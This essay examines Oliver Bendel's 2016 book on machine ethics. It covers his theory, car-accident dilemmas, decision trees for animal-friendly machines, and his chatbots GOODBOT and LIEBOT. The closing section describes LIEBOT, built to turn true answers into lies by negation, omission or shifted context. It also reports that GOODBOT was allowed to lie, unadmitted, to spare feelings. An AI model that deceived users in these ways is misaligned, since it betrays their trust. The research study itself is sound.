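# Oliver Bendel's "Die Moral in der Maschine" (2016)

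## The book, its author and its idea of machine morality

*Die Moral in der Maschine: Beiträge zu Roboter- und Maschinenethik* ("Morality in the Machine: Contributions to Robot Ethics and Machine Ethics") is a 2016 collection of essays by Oliver Bendel, a philosopher and information scientist who teaches in Switzerland. Its subject is machine ethics, the discipline that studies and builds machines whose decisions follow moral rules or aims. One example is a vacuum cleaner that stops for insects. Another would be a car that chose between two possible victims in an accident. Bendel uses "morality" to mean the rules or aims that people have built into these machines, without implying that the machines are conscious or have free will.

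The fullest citation of the book is in the bibliography of *Das Moralmenü*, an article in the online magazine Telepolis, which includes the title and subtitle, the place (Hannover), the publisher (Heise Medien) and the year (2016). *Scientist*, the career page on Bendel's website, also lists the book under Heise Medien. The author's note to his essay *Der Roboter im Roboter* ("The Robot in the Robot"), in the third 2016 issue of the Swiss journal *swissfuture*, lists it as one of his two current books.

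Searches of the German National Library and the Heise shop found no entry for the book, and no table of contents, page count, ISBN or review has been found either. It is also unclear whether the book was published on paper, as an e-book or as both. Heise also hosted Telepolis at the time, and Bendel published an article there in May 2016 about one of his chatbots, according to a notice from his university, *The GOODBOT Project* (2016). The book may belong to a Telepolis series, but no source confirms this. The essays discussed below are therefore Bendel's writing from the same years, each with its own date, and any of them may or may not be in the book.

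### From teaching agents to moral machines

Bendel, born in Ulm in 1968, studied philosophy, German philology and information science at the University of Konstanz. His interests included Descartes, Hume, animal ethics, information ethics and robot ethics. In 1999 he moved to the University of St. Gallen as a project manager and doctoral researcher. According to *Artificial Life and the Virtual Girlfriend* (2026), a post on his website, he first planned a dissertation on learning and knowledge portals but soon switched to chatbots, voice assistants and the bodies and faces designers gave them, a subject that had fascinated him from an early age. He had been experimenting with dialogue systems since 1996.

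Bendel's doctorate dealt with pedagogical agents, human-like programs that guide and instruct people in a learning environment. He gave several pages to the company Artificial Life, known for a CD-ROM on which a chatbot with a realistic avatar led users through Einstein's life and work. A 378-page book on the topic, *Pädagogische Agenten im Corporate E-Learning*, followed in 2003. Bendel was convinced that such agents would soon be widespread in classrooms and offices. In *Der Roboter im Roboter* he admits that he was wrong and says he was surprised when chatbots came back into fashion more than a decade later.

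In April 2009 Bendel became a professor at the School of Business of the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland. He dates his research on machine ethics from 2012, when he wrote an entry on the term for a German business encyclopaedia and an article, *Die Moral der Maschinen* (2012), for the Swiss IT news site inside-it.ch. The university's repository lists the article as a magazine piece for practitioners. That year he also chose four kinds of robot to work on: self-driving cars, civilian drones, care and therapy robots, and chatbots, which he called somewhat out of fashion. By June 2016 he was answering questions from the German parliament's committee on digital affairs, in *Auswirkungen der Robotik auf Arbeit, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (2016).

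### A discipline that reflects and a discipline that builds

Bendel distinguishes between terms that other writers often treat as the same. Information ethics, as his lecture slides *Softwareroboter in der Informationsgesellschaft* (2017) define it, is about morality in the information society, meaning how people behave and ought to behave when they offer or use information technology and digital media. Machine ethics is about the morality of machines themselves, above all partly or fully autonomous systems such as software agents, certain robots and drones, computers in automated trading, and self-driving cars.

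Entries in Bendel's dictionary *300 Keywords Informationsethik* (2016) illustrate the difference between information ethics and machine ethics. Glasses that show a cloud of personal data around a passer-by can violate that person's control over information, which is a matter for information ethics. A chatbot that says something untrue, insults someone's dignity or fails as a conversation partner in an emergency raises questions for machine ethics, because the system's own behaviour needs to change.

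In the foreword, signed in October 2015, Bendel describes information ethics as essentially a discipline of reflection and machine ethics as one of design. He writes that information ethics takes only a head and some understanding of practical things, while machine ethics requires picking up the screwdriver at some point. A summary of his 2018 article in the magazine *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (APuZ) also contrasts machine ethics with the classical fields of applied ethics in this way, and adds that machine ethics, together with robotics and artificial intelligence, produces both moral and immoral machines. In a note to *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* (2019) ("Why Do We Need Machine Ethics?"), he goes further and argues that a machine ethics that never attempts anything concrete does not deserve the name.

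Robot ethics is harder to classify. In *Über gute und böse Maschinen* ("On Good and Evil Machines", 2013), an article for the Swiss IT magazine *ict*, Bendel calls it both a germ cell and a special field of machine ethics. In his account, robot ethics became a serious discipline in the 1990s, when robots were the most conspicuous autonomous systems and human-like ones prompted the question of whether a robot could be a subject of morality. The field needed a wider name once trading programs, drones and driverless cars spread.

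Bendel says in *Der Roboter im Roboter* that parts of robot ethics deal with the rights of machines and that machine ethics does not. If robot ethics is a special field of machine ethics, it is odd that it covers a topic the larger discipline does not.

Bendel is also undecided, or at least flexible, about where machine ethics belongs. In 2013 he allowed that it could fall within the ethics of information and technology or stand on the same level as human ethics, and in the 2015 foreword he leans towards the second. The choice matters because a branch of applied ethics would still study what people do, in this case the people who build machines. If machine ethics is instead the counterpart of human ethics, machines are a second kind of thing whose conduct can be called moral, and Bendel has to explain in what sense a machine has a morality at all.

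### A metaphor, and perhaps a goal

In *Der Roboter im Roboter*, Bendel writes that one may treat the term "machine morality" just as one treats "artificial intelligence". He argues that metaphors constantly enter the language, become fixed as technical terms, then lose their fixed meaning and disappear. A speaker who puts such a word in context and explains it will be understood. The term may also describe a goal as well as being a metaphor, since machines could one day have a morality that deserves the name.

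*Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* gives the history behind the comparison. For the first forty or fifty years of artificial intelligence, critics complained that the field made no progress and that its systems could not be intelligent. Bendel argues that some of them failed to see or accept that one can speak metaphorically or with a future aim in mind. He thinks machine ethics now meets the same misunderstanding. In his view, some metaphors distort the facts, such as calling the brain a computer or an organism an algorithm, but others are the only way to make a process intelligible. He recommends flagging the simplification and saying why one is using it.

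The same text distinguishes a weak machine ethics, which simulates human morality, from a strong one, which aims at actual morality. Bendel also mentions a machine morality that lacks the weaknesses of human morality, or one that is entirely different from it, though he wonders whether "morality" would still be the right word for the entirely different kind. He believes that machines cannot and will not develop self-consciousness, but he thinks the research is worthwhile because it may lead to something related. He says that even a machine that behaved morally in exactly the way a person does would still be a machine.

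Bendel later coined a term for the modest reading. On his website, *Terms and Concepts Introduced by Oliver Bendel* describes a "proxy machine with proxy morality", which carries out moral rules that humans have defined and has neither consciousness nor responsibility of its own. This definition is clearer than the metaphor and more modest, because on this account all the morality comes from the people who wrote the rules.

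Bendel's analogy with artificial intelligence does answer the complaint that the word "morality" is illegitimate from the start when applied to machines, since nobody now refuses to talk about artificial intelligence on the ground that computers have no minds. But the word "intelligence" gained acceptance largely through performance that an outsider can check, such as whether a program wins a chess game. Progress in machine morality has no comparable test, because two people can watch a drone turn away from its target, agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it acted well. The success of artificial intelligence is therefore weaker evidence for machine morality than Bendel's comparison suggests. Philosophers have also objected to the term "machine morality" itself.

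Bendel says that he thought about robot rights as a student and has rejected them ever since. This is consistent with his support for machine morality, because a machine can have moral rules to follow without others owing it anything. But the essay gives no reason for the rejection. The closest he comes to one is in the 2019 notes, where he remarks that plants may communicate and sense things but cannot suffer or do anything consciously, and where he denies that machines have self-consciousness. Together, these remarks suggest the argument that rights require the ability to suffer or self-awareness, and that machines have neither. Many philosophers would accept that argument, but Bendel does not make it in these texts, and his own view that something "related" to self-consciousness may emerge would make it somewhat harder to defend.

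### Which ethical theories a machine can run

For a machine to follow moral rules or aims, someone has to choose them and put them into a form that a computer can process. *Über gute und böse Maschinen* goes through the main theories of normative ethics in light of this requirement.

Duty ethics, the tradition of Kant, judges an act by whether it follows a rule. Bendel proposes a rule-based formal system for it. Rules can conflict, so the designer either ranks them or links them to cases that the machine has experienced and stored. His example is a military drone instructed to kill every terrorist and to kill no civilian. If the second instruction takes priority, the drone turns away when it finds its target in a crowd.

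Bendel then asks whether people will still find this reasonable if, a week later, the terrorist has an aeroplane flown into a nuclear power station. He adds that it is perhaps lucky that drones are generally not yet fully autonomous. The difficulty is that in a strict ranking, the weaker rule counts for nothing once the stronger one applies, whether sparing the crowd leads to one later death or a hundred thousand. But Bendel is judging the rule by its results, and a committed follower of Kant could reply that the terrorist is to blame for the power station and that the drone did right. The example therefore shows that ranked rules can lead to terrible outcomes, but not that they are the wrong rules.

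Consequence ethics judges acts by their outcomes. Bendel calls it a promising candidate and describes two ways to implement it. Designers who like decentralised approaches can use agent-based systems, and those who prefer a central decision can use a formula. In a term paper, one of his students had invented such a formula for a self-driving car to use in an accident. The car uses it to weigh the options and choose the one that minimises damage and danger to life and limb.

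The article does not print the student's formula, but the usual form of such a calculation is simple. For each available action *a*, the machine works out an expected harm

H(a) = Σ p(i | a) · h(i),

where *p(i | a)* is the probability of outcome *i* if the machine does *a*, and *h(i)* is a number for how bad that outcome is. It then takes the action with the lowest total. Suppose that driving straight on carries a 10 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, and that swerving is certain to break the passenger's leg. If a death counts as 100 and a broken leg as 5, the totals are 10 and 5, and the car swerves. If the designer raises the leg to 15, the car drives on. The arithmetic is trivial and the moral decision sits entirely in the numbers that somebody entered beforehand.

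Bendel briefly notes that it is an open question whether the people affected could always accept the result. This reservation is relevant, since a pedestrian and a passenger are unlikely to agree on the numbers, but he doesn't develop it. By 2016 his position had hardened, and he did not want cars to make life-and-death decisions about people by weighing alternatives.

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from good character. Bendel suggests that a machine could approach it through adaptive or self-learning systems. It would acquire exemplary traits, and the right action would then follow automatically from their interplay. He "dares to doubt" that this would always be a good action. He does not say why, but there are clear reasons for doubt. In an interview that APuZ reprinted in 2018, the Berlin computer scientist Raúl Rojas explained that a system which learns from large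 amounts of data finds only patterns, and that the data contain all our values, contradictions and prejudices. Such a system can learn to recognise a cat and still be unable to explain why it is a cat. A machine that learned its virtues in this way would also pick up the vices of its examples, and could not give reasons for its actions.

Bendel observes from this survey that most classical theories seem to suit machines well, while most modern ones, such as the existentialist and materialist approaches, suit them less well. He leaves it to philosophers to explain why. A plausible explanation for existentialism is that Sartre held that people choose without any prior rule to excuse them, and a device that consists of prior rules is poorly suited to choosing that way.

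The article's practical argument for machine morality is a dilemma about fully autonomous machines. A ban, which Human Rights Watch was demanding for weapons, may block innovation or prove impossible to enforce. If the machines are allowed, people must either restrict them, which Bendel calls a contradiction in terms, or tame them with the help of morality. He adds that campaigning against certain weapons deserves the highest esteem, and in the 2019 notes he supports a ban on the use of combat robots, though not on research into them.

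A machine can be autonomous within limits, just as a train driver makes real decisions without leaving the rails, so the supposed contradiction is the weak point of the argument. Bendel himself proposed such a limit in 2016, when he suggested keeping autonomous cars to the roads between settlements, chiefly motorways. He had also come to think that complex moral machines, which must weigh matters as grave as whose life to save, should be used only in extreme cases, if at all, such as when an evil power threatens. In his own building work he concentrated on simple moral machines, which follow a few fixed rules in a narrow setting.

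In the 2013 article, Bendel compared morality with language, which had proved the project of a century. He wrote that no program yet understood, formulated and translated texts satisfactorily, and he took this as a sign of how hard morality would be. Large language models can now do these things, so the example soon became outdated. *Towards Moral Prompt Engineering* reports that in 2024 Myriam Rellstab, a student in a project Bendel had initiated, was using instructions in ordinary prose to tame OpenAI's GPT-4o. She didn't need a ranked list of formal rules or a harm formula to begin.

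### Writing for people who are not philosophers

*Über gute und böse Maschinen* and *Der Roboter im Roboter* are both written for readers who may never have read a book on ethics. The earlier article begins with questions about whether machines can be good or evil, whether machine ethics has a right to exist, and whether it is a rival of human ethics or its counterpart. A photograph of a drone is captioned "Does it know what is good or evil?" The examples come from ordinary life, such as shoppers asking a company's chatbot which sofas are in stock and then whether it is in a relationship.

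Students supply much of the book's evidence. Besides the accident formula, it includes a term paper whose author put alarming sentences to commercial chatbots, among them "Should I kill myself?" Most of the replies were angry, uncomprehending or in riddles. Only one chatbot gave a seemingly suitable answer to the question about suicide, a national telephone hotline, but the number was of no use to the person the student was pretending to be. The experiment is slight, with no count of the chatbots or the questions. But it shows the reader at once, as pages of definitions would not, why somebody might want a better-behaved machine, and it gave Bendel a problem that he could try to solve by building one.

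*Der Roboter im Roboter* is looser and funnier. Several of its headings are predictions, starting with the claim that people will send the autonomous car out to fetch a pizza. The waiter can throw the box inside, but to collect a sofa the car will need gripping arms or a second robot on board that gets out and loads it, which explains the title. Bendel described the idea to Frank Rinderknecht, head of the Swiss concept-car firm Rinspeed, in July 2016 and reports that he seemed quite interested. Bendel calls the car of the future a bloated smartphone with a "stool-chair-bed-hammock" for a seat. He also discusses a Google patent for gluing a struck pedestrian to the bonnet like a fly to flypaper, which saves the victim unless a further collision crushes him.

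Bendel writes in the first person about what he proposes, what he once got wrong and what he will not accept, so the reader always knows that the judgements are his. A philosopher writing for a journal might hide the same preferences behind a survey of positions. Bendel is also quick to limit his claims, and in his author's note of 2013 he writes that machine ethics must cope with setbacks and practise modesty.

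Bendel often gives verdicts without his reasons. In the 2013 article, he asks a series of questions about a teaching program that lies to its pupils and, like the evil spirit in Descartes, makes them unsure of their own ideas. He asks how we would judge such a program morally and answers only that we might learn to doubt our machines and trust ourselves more. He closes by saying that some machines urgently need human morality and others do not deserve it, but he does not explain how to tell them apart. In the passage on accidents in *Der Roboter im Roboter*, he writes that the street is no battlefield and that machines that let the girl live and kill the pensioner have no business there. He bases this on years of work on the subject, but he only mentions the dilemmas he invented along the way and does not take the reader through them. He also rejects the obvious alternative, a random choice,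 without giving a reason.

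## Self-driving cars and animals on the road

Bendel had already worked through his dilemmas in *Robots between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* (2015), an article for a Brazilian journal. In it, he takes old thought experiments about people and replaces the person who has to choose with a machine.

### Old dilemmas with machines in them

The best-known dilemma is the trolley problem, which the British philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A runaway railway trolley is heading towards five people, and the question is whether one may save them by diverting it onto another track, where it would kill one person. In Bendel's robot car problem, the brakes of a self-driving car fail as it speeds towards a group of five. The car could pass them on one side, but a man standing there cannot jump out of the way. Bendel considers this essentially the same problem. One difference is that a person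 beside a railway track decides once, whereas a programmer decides in advance for every car that runs the software.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson changed the case so that someone has to push a fat man onto the track to stop the trolley. His death is then the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. In Bendel's version, the car's steering has almost failed as well. Two groups are ahead, and a fat man whose body would stop the car is standing in front of one of them. The car can either hit the man to stop or steer towards the other group and perhaps kill more people.

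Bendel lists possible answers without choosing one. The car could follow fixed rules or compare consequences using his student's harm-minimising formula, whose criteria include age, health and the number of people. It could choose at random, as some companies had proposed. It could also destroy itself and its passengers, on the principle that whoever causes an accident bears the responsibility. That principle fits a reckless driver better than a passenger who is only riding in the car.

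Carneades' lay-by, also called the parking bay of Carneades, adapts an ancient puzzle about two shipwrecked people and a plank that can carry only one of them. Bendel moves it to a motorway, where a heavy lorry is coming the wrong way and two self-driving cars can each save their owner only by reaching the same tiny lay-by. He finds it less cynical to let a formula or a throw of the dice decide here, where two parties compete to survive, than in the robot car problem, where one party endangers everybody else and has to pick a victim. He also suggests that the situation might count as self-defence. That seems wrong, because the danger comes from the lorry and neither car is attacking the other. His worry that owners might pay for priority or falsify their data to win is better founded.

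Buridan's robot is named after the ass that starves between two bundles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Bendel applies the idea to a service robot that several customers address at once, and to a combat robot that is hunting a terrorist and meets the man's virtuous identical twin. He uses these cases to show that a machine can fail by not deciding at all. Bendel would have the combat robot gather more information by questioning the brothers and taking their fingerprints, and hold both until it is sure. More information would help identify the terrorist, but it would not help the ass, which already knows everything about the hay. A car with half a second left would also have no time to gather it.

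Bendel distrusted the debate that such cases had produced. In a September 2015 conference paper, published in *Angewandte Forschung in der Wirtschaftsinformatik* (edited by Barton, Erdlenbruch and colleagues), he complains that people mostly use the trolley problem tendentiously, to show either that moral machines are hardly possible or that the public will accept robot cars only once somebody finds a "world formula". Matzner (2019) later criticised trolley problems on grounds meant to hold even for readers who consider such dilemmas relevant. One weakness is that they stipulate who will die on each path, while a real car has only uncertain estimates. Trolley problems are still useful for exposing the principle behind a piece of software, and Bendel's own proposal for the roads needs that kind of examination.

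### Why he would keep the cars on the motorway

*Die Moral in der Maschine* covers self-driving cars, among other subjects. The blog of Bendel's institute announced it in February 2016 as a Telepolis book and linked to an e-book edition. The blog described the contents as popular-science and journalistic pieces from 2012 to 2016 that had appeared in Swiss and German newspapers, magazines and online platforms. Straumann, who writes the blog, also quotes interviews Bendel gave that spring in *Menschenleben sind keine Rechengrösse* (2016) and other posts. The interviews supply some steps missing from Bendel's essay *Der Roboter im Roboter*.

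Bendel starts from the prediction that autonomous cars will cause accidents and will have to decide whom they kill. He expects such situations to become more common if the cars drive in towns.

An obvious objection is that the car can simply brake. Bendel replies that brakes sometimes fail, though rarely, and that even full braking often comes too late. The physics supports him. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a reaction delay *t* and a deceleration *a*, needs a distance of

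d = vt + v²/2a

to stop. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which is realistic on a dry road, that comes to about 15 metres at 50 km/h and 89 metres at 130 km/h. The car cannot stop for anyone who steps out closer than that. But this only establishes that collisions will happen. For a dilemma, the car must also be able to steer, and there must be people on every path it could take. Bendel offers no estimate of how often that occurs.

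Bendel contrasts the car with a human driver, who wrenches the wheel round in desperation or spots a way out in a lucid second. In an interview with the newspaper *Der Sonntag*, he suggests that a moral question may not even arise for the human, because everything happens too fast. The machine can evaluate many observations in an instant and then drive on, swerve or brake. Because it is this fast, what used to be a reflex becomes a choice, and somebody is responsible for it.

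Bendel does not want cars to decide by weighing one person against another or by using a random generator. Rinderknecht, the concept-car maker, had suggested an "intuitive machine" to him, and Bendel says only that one can think about it. He proposes using the cars where accidents are unlikely, between settlements and above all on European-style motorways. He told *Der Sonntag* that he would ban them from city traffic "at the moment", because cities are too complicated. He also wanted hybrid cars in which people could still intervene, and he thought Google's plan to remove the steering wheel and pedals was a mistake.

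Bendel's objection to weighing lives does not seem absolute, since he allows an exception for extreme cases, such as when an evil power threatens us. He does not say how grave the threat must be or who would declare it.

A car that never ranks people still needs a rule for what to do when it cannot stop, and that rule will determine whom it hits. Even if the programmer declines to choose a rule, the car will still do something. Suppose five people stand ahead and one stands to the side, and everyone the car hits will die. If it brakes and stays in its lane, five people die. If it steers towards the one person, one dies. If it picks between these options with equal probability, three die on average.

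Bendel could answer that the rules differ morally even though each produces victims. Braking in lane takes no account of anyone's age, health or worth, so the machine doesn't "qualify and disqualify" people, which is his real complaint. That position is defensible, but the rule also ignores the number of victims, and *Der Roboter im Roboter* never says whether he would accept five deaths to avoid a calculation. Handing control back to the driver doesn't help much either, because a passenger watching a film cannot take over in the last second.

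Restricting self-driving cars to motorways does not remove the problem either, since Bendel's own lay-by dilemma is set on one. The restriction makes forced choices rarer, which is a good reason for it, but the few that remain happen at higher speed. Any assessment of the proposal also has to include the people whom human drivers would injure in the towns where Bendel would not let the machines drive.

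A 2025 study by Hatemo, Weickhardt, Gisler and Bendel gives some support to Bendel's worry about ranking. According to the summary in *Abstracts*, a page on Bendel's website, they gave three language models (LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen) versions of the trolley problem that differed in the age, nationality and gender of the people involved, and compared the answers with human survey data. Mistral tended to intervene too much and Qwen less, while nationality in particular shifted the models' choices. The models were answering text prompts, not driving, but the result suggests that a trained system can rank people even if nobody wrote a ranking into it.

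### A car that brakes for animals

Bendel thought a machine could choose whether to brake for an animal. In the *Stuttgarter Zeitung*, he wondered whether one could build a car that brakes for the last frog of its kind if nobody is driving behind. His method for designing such a car is the annotated decision tree, which he explains for an American audience in *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (2016).

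The designer first defines the machine and one narrow task, such as braking, and then the moral aim and the possible final actions. After that, the designer writes the first question, which must have a yes-or-no answer that the sensors can supply. Each answer leads to another question or to an action. The designer notes the reasons for the questions beside them. Moral reasons are obligatory, and reasons of economy or operational safety are optional. Bendel recommends numbering the notes and using 10 to 20 questions so that the decision tree fits on a screen. Finally, the designer checks the tree for loops, dead ends and contradictions.

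For a car that meets an animal, Bendel's description of the tree comes to this:

| Question | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an object in the lane less than 40 metres ahead? | Only an object in the car's path calls for a decision | If no, drive on; if yes, go to the next question |
| Is it a human being? | Human life and health come first, with no comparison between people | If yes, emergency braking |
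| Is it an animal, and of what species? | Saving animals' lives and protecting rare species | Avoid larger animals and give rare ones special consideration |
| Is the animal an insect or a mollusc? | Braking for it would be uneconomical and defeat the purpose of driving | If yes, drive on |
| Is it a large thing? | Damage to the car and danger to its passengers | If yes, brake |

A hedgehog 30 metres ahead would pass the first question, fail the second and bring the car to a stop under the third. The car would run over a beetle in the same place. Bendel defends the exemption for insects by arguing that a car which spared them would brake constantly, or not move at all in summer. Convenience therefore overrides an animal's life here, and the notes make that visible to anyone who wants to object. This visibility is the best feature of the method, because the same decision could easily go unnoticed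 in a long piece of code.

The 40-metre figure is a placeholder that Bendel says a formula should replace, since the distance is too short at high speed and too long at low speed. By the calculation above, it is more than twice what a car needs at 50 km/h and less than half of what it needs at 130 km/h, a speed for the roads where he wants autonomous cars to run.

The tree also gives the rule for people that *Der Roboter im Roboter* lacks. The car brakes for any human being and does not compare one with another. Bendel says that it need not weigh thousands of alternatives or determine the value of individuals or groups. But emergency braking can injure someone in the car behind. Bendel says that braking systems must take account of tailgating cars, though he lists no such question in describing the tree. Adding one would be easy for the frog, because the person behind comes first. But if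 a child were on the road and a motorcyclist were close behind, the designer would again have to compare two human lives.

Bendel himself points out that sensor readings may be uncertain, that people may trick the sensors with optical methods, and that the moral module may conflict with the driving module. Uncertainty is a particular problem for a tree of yes-or-no questions, since a small chance that the shape ahead is a child should matter more than a large chance that it is a fox. He mentions Bayesian networks, which work with probabilities, as an alternative. He also concedes that a designer in a hurry might apply only a layman's understanding of ethics.

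### LADYBIRD, the vacuum cleaner that stops

Bendel used the same method to design his best-known animal-friendly machine, LADYBIRD, a robot vacuum cleaner that spares useful insects, which he had sketched in 2014. Bendel (2017) explains in *LADYBIRD* that the machine checks whether something lies in its path, whether it is an animal and how big it is. A cat is in no danger because it doesn't fit into the nozzle, but a ladybird does, so the machine stops. It can also alert the user, who may then carry the insect outside.

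Recognising a ladybird takes a colour sensor to detect red or yellow, pattern recognition to measure the dots, and then image recognition to check the whole shape. Bendel wants the machine to use all three, because a piece of pizza can also be red with dots, and the machine should remove it.

In 2017 three of Bendel's students built a prototype from ready-made modules and wrote the rules in Java. According to *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (2019), the small mobile robot could recognise ladybirds or similar objects and paused its work when they were present. The project showed that the idea can work, though "similar objects" leaves some doubt about how well the robot could distinguish ladybirds from things that looked like them.

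Bendel thinks animals suit simple moral machines because protecting them is hardly controversial and designers can experiment without great risk. He adds that ranking species repels few people if it saves lives, and that road signs for migrating toads have already made the idea familiar. In the home, a vacuum cleaner only has to do what its owner would do, so it doesn't need the global ethics that critics often say moral machines require. Customers who want spiders gone can buy a model that makes an exception for them, much as other customers choose organic food.

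The claim that there is little controversy is too optimistic. Bendel notes that many people would rather drive over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten, and at one event an audience member described ladybirds as little monsters. Philosophers disagree too. Someone who cares about each animal's suffering has no reason to favour a rare frog over a common one, while a conservationist does. Bendel's better argument is that mistakes in this area do less harm, at least indoors. But the owner's taste cannot settle what a car does on a public road, because braking for an animal puts strangers at risk. Bendel has kept working on the subject, and the announcement *ACI 2026* describes a paper in which he proposes animal-machine interaction as its own discipline.

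### German rules and driverless taxis

In February 2016 Klaus Schartel, who headed a legal department at Daimler, told the Swiss *Sonntagszeitung* that German law did not allow a manufacturer to program a car to choose one person over another. In 2017 a commission appointed by the German transport ministry took a position close to Bendel's. Bendel had by then given the Bundestag written evidence on robotics, though nothing indicates that it influenced the commission.

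The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) set out 20 rules in its report *Automated and Connected Driving*. In an unavoidable accident, the software may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and it may not offset victims against one another. The commission also held that nobody can standardise a true choice between lives in advance. It gave human life priority over animals and property, as does Bendel's decision tree.

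The commission took a different position on two points. It said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, so a car could take into account how many people would be injured, but not their personal features. It also considered automated systems acceptable if they reduced harm overall compared with human drivers, and it did not confine them to motorways.

Germany's law on autonomous driving, which took effect in July 2021, made part of this a technical requirement. A driverless vehicle must have a system that avoids and reduces harm and gives human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law permits such vehicles in approved operating areas, which can include city streets. Nobody needs to sit at the wheel, but a human supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle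 off remotely. This keeps some of the human control Bendel wanted, although a remote supervisor cannot steer the vehicle in the last half-second.

In the United States, self-driving cars went onto city streets, where Bendel had not wanted them. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, carried passengers there long before it opened freeway rides to the public, the reverse of the order he proposed. By the company's own published figures, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

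Bendel said only that he would ban the cars from cities "at the moment", and he was writing about prototypes. But his ban assumed that cities are too complicated and that the cars should start on motorways, and that assumption has held up poorly. Waymo's safety figures don't show what a car does when it must hit one person or another, so they don't answer his moral objection. If the company is right, though, keeping the cars out of cities because of that objection would leave people there facing human drivers, who injure others far more often.

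## Chatbots that help and chatbots that lie

Bendel did not want cars to decide about human lives, but he designed his first moral chatbot for people who might be suicidal. The idea came from the student test he reported in *ict* in 2013, in which most chatbots responded badly to sentences about suicide and killing, and the only helpline offered was of no use to the user. In *Chatbots als Artefakte der Maschinenethik* (2018), Bendel dates the test to 2012 and says that it covered widely used products. Some chatbots replied that the subject did not interest them. Others kept returning to the topic their owners had programmed them for, which Bendel thinks one could hardly hold against them.

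### GOODBOT's seven rules

Bendel (2013) set out seven rules for a better chatbot, which he called GOODBOT, in the magazine article *Good Bot, Bad Bot*. No one had built the chatbot yet. He wrote that researchers had studied how chatbots function and how believable they seem, while machine ethics had looked more at what machines do than at what they say.

| GOODBOT's rule | Bendel's reason |
|---|---|
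| 1. It makes clear that it is a machine | The user should not slip into an illusory world |
| 2. It takes the user's problems seriously and helps where it can | The conversation must never make things worse |
| 3. It does not hurt the user by its words, looks or gestures | Designers can check, for example, that an avatar does not mock a nationality |
| 4. It does not lie, or makes clear that it is lying | Such a conversation depends on trust |
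| 5. It is no moralist and indulges in "cyberhedonism" | It should be quick-witted, funny company |
| 6. It is no informer and does not analyse conversations | The user should be safe and feel safe |
| 7. After a while it nudges the user back to reality | A chatbot can keep track of the time spent with it |

*The GOODBOT Project*, Bendel's Telepolis article of May 2016, reports that three business informatics students built the prototype in 2013 and 2014 and changed two of the rules. The fourth rule had allowed the chatbot to lie only if it admitted to the lie. In the students' version, GOODBOT generally does not lie unless the truth would hurt the user, and it no longer has to admit to lying. This lets the chatbot spare the user's feelings, but it weakens the trust the rule was meant to protect, because a user who asks whether things will get better can no longer tell a true answer from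 a soothing one.

The sixth rule now lets GOODBOT analyse a conversation to improve its own statements and questions. The program could hardly have worked without this change, since it has to analyse what people type to detect that anything is wrong.

### How GOODBOT decides that someone needs help

GOODBOT first asks for the user's name, age, gender and place of residence, and about their situation and interests. These answers may already put the user in a critical category, depending on age and work. The program then switches from "inquirer" to "listener" and keeps rating what the user types.

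To do this, the students wrote a special knowledge base of words and sentences, including "suicide", "rampage" and "I've lost my job". Each match adds points to the user's total. While the total is low, GOODBOT gives the stock replies of an ordinary chatbot. As the total rises, GOODBOT escalates. On the first two levels it asks further questions and tries to calm or cheer up the user. On the third it refers the user to an emergency helpline. Bendel adds in *Das GOODBOT-Projekt* (2018) that GOODBOT encourages the user to seek human help.

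The Telepolis article gives no point values, but invented ones show how a word list can fail. Suppose the chatbot shows the helpline at 10 points, and "suicide" earns 5 and a lost job 3. A pupil who mentions suicide twice while asking for help with an essay gets the helpline. A man who writes that he has given away his dog and said goodbye to his sister scores nothing, because none of his words are on the list. A lower threshold would catch more of the people who score some points, but it would also cause more false alarms and still miss him. Negation causes trouble too, since "I would never kill myself" contains almost the same words as a threat.

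Bendel acknowledges that GOODBOT recognised problems because its designers had anticipated certain emotive words. In March 2018 he started a successor, BESTBOT, which was also to use facial recognition. It would compare what users typed with how they looked, and ideally point out contradictions and give probabilities. Bendel admits that this moral machine contains an immoral one, because protecting users this way might compromise their privacy, especially if an outsider got into the system. Facial recognition is also hard to reconcile with the rule that the chatbot must not be an informer.

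The helpline feature was meant to correct the fault the student had found in 2012. GOODBOT was supposed to use the user's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, to work out which country's helpline to offer. The designers had decided in advance that in an emergency this help would take priority over privacy. But the prototype ran on a single computer without a web connection, and Bendel concedes in the 2018 chapter on chatbots that the function worked only to a limited extent. It would have been simpler to choose the helpline based on where the user lived, which the program had already asked.

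Bendel claims only that such a machine is possible and that it differs from an ordinary chatbot. He also warns that GOODBOT's replies might give someone dangerous thoughts. Neither the Telepolis article nor the 2018 chapter reports a trial with people in distress, so the project offers no evidence that GOODBOT would have helped them.

Bendel calls GOODBOT a simple moral machine, which may seem strange when a life is at stake. In a note to *Das GOODBOT-Projekt*, he grants that a dialogue is a fairly complex situation but defends the label because everything happens in language. A better defence is that GOODBOT, unlike the car in his dilemmas, never has to sacrifice one person to save another. It can only ask, comfort or refer, and the hard part is recognising when to do each.

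### LIEBOT, which needs the truth in order to lie

Bendel's next chatbot reversed GOODBOT's fourth rule. He had been thinking about lying machines since 2013, when he published *Der Lügenbot und andere Münchhausen-Maschinen* in the magazine CyberPress. He calls a machine with language abilities a Munchausen machine if it systematically tells untruths, like the baron known for his tall stories. His example is a weather report that gives the temperature in Basel as 20 degrees instead of 19 to attract tourists.

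In 2016 the student Kevin Schwegler built a prototype, LIEBOT, for his bachelor's thesis. When a user asked a question, the program searched the internet for an answer that was probably true and then falsified it. Bendel stresses that the source material had to be correct, because the program made its false answers by altering true ones.

*The LIEBOT Project* (Bendel, Schwegler and Richards, 2016) lists ten strategies from the thesis, of which the prototype used seven. The simplest is to negate a statement. Others leave something out, add something, change the tense, alter a comparative or superlative, shift the context or tamper with the question. LIEBOT could also draw on a database of falsehoods, or replace one piece of information with another, chosen at random or by a targeted search.

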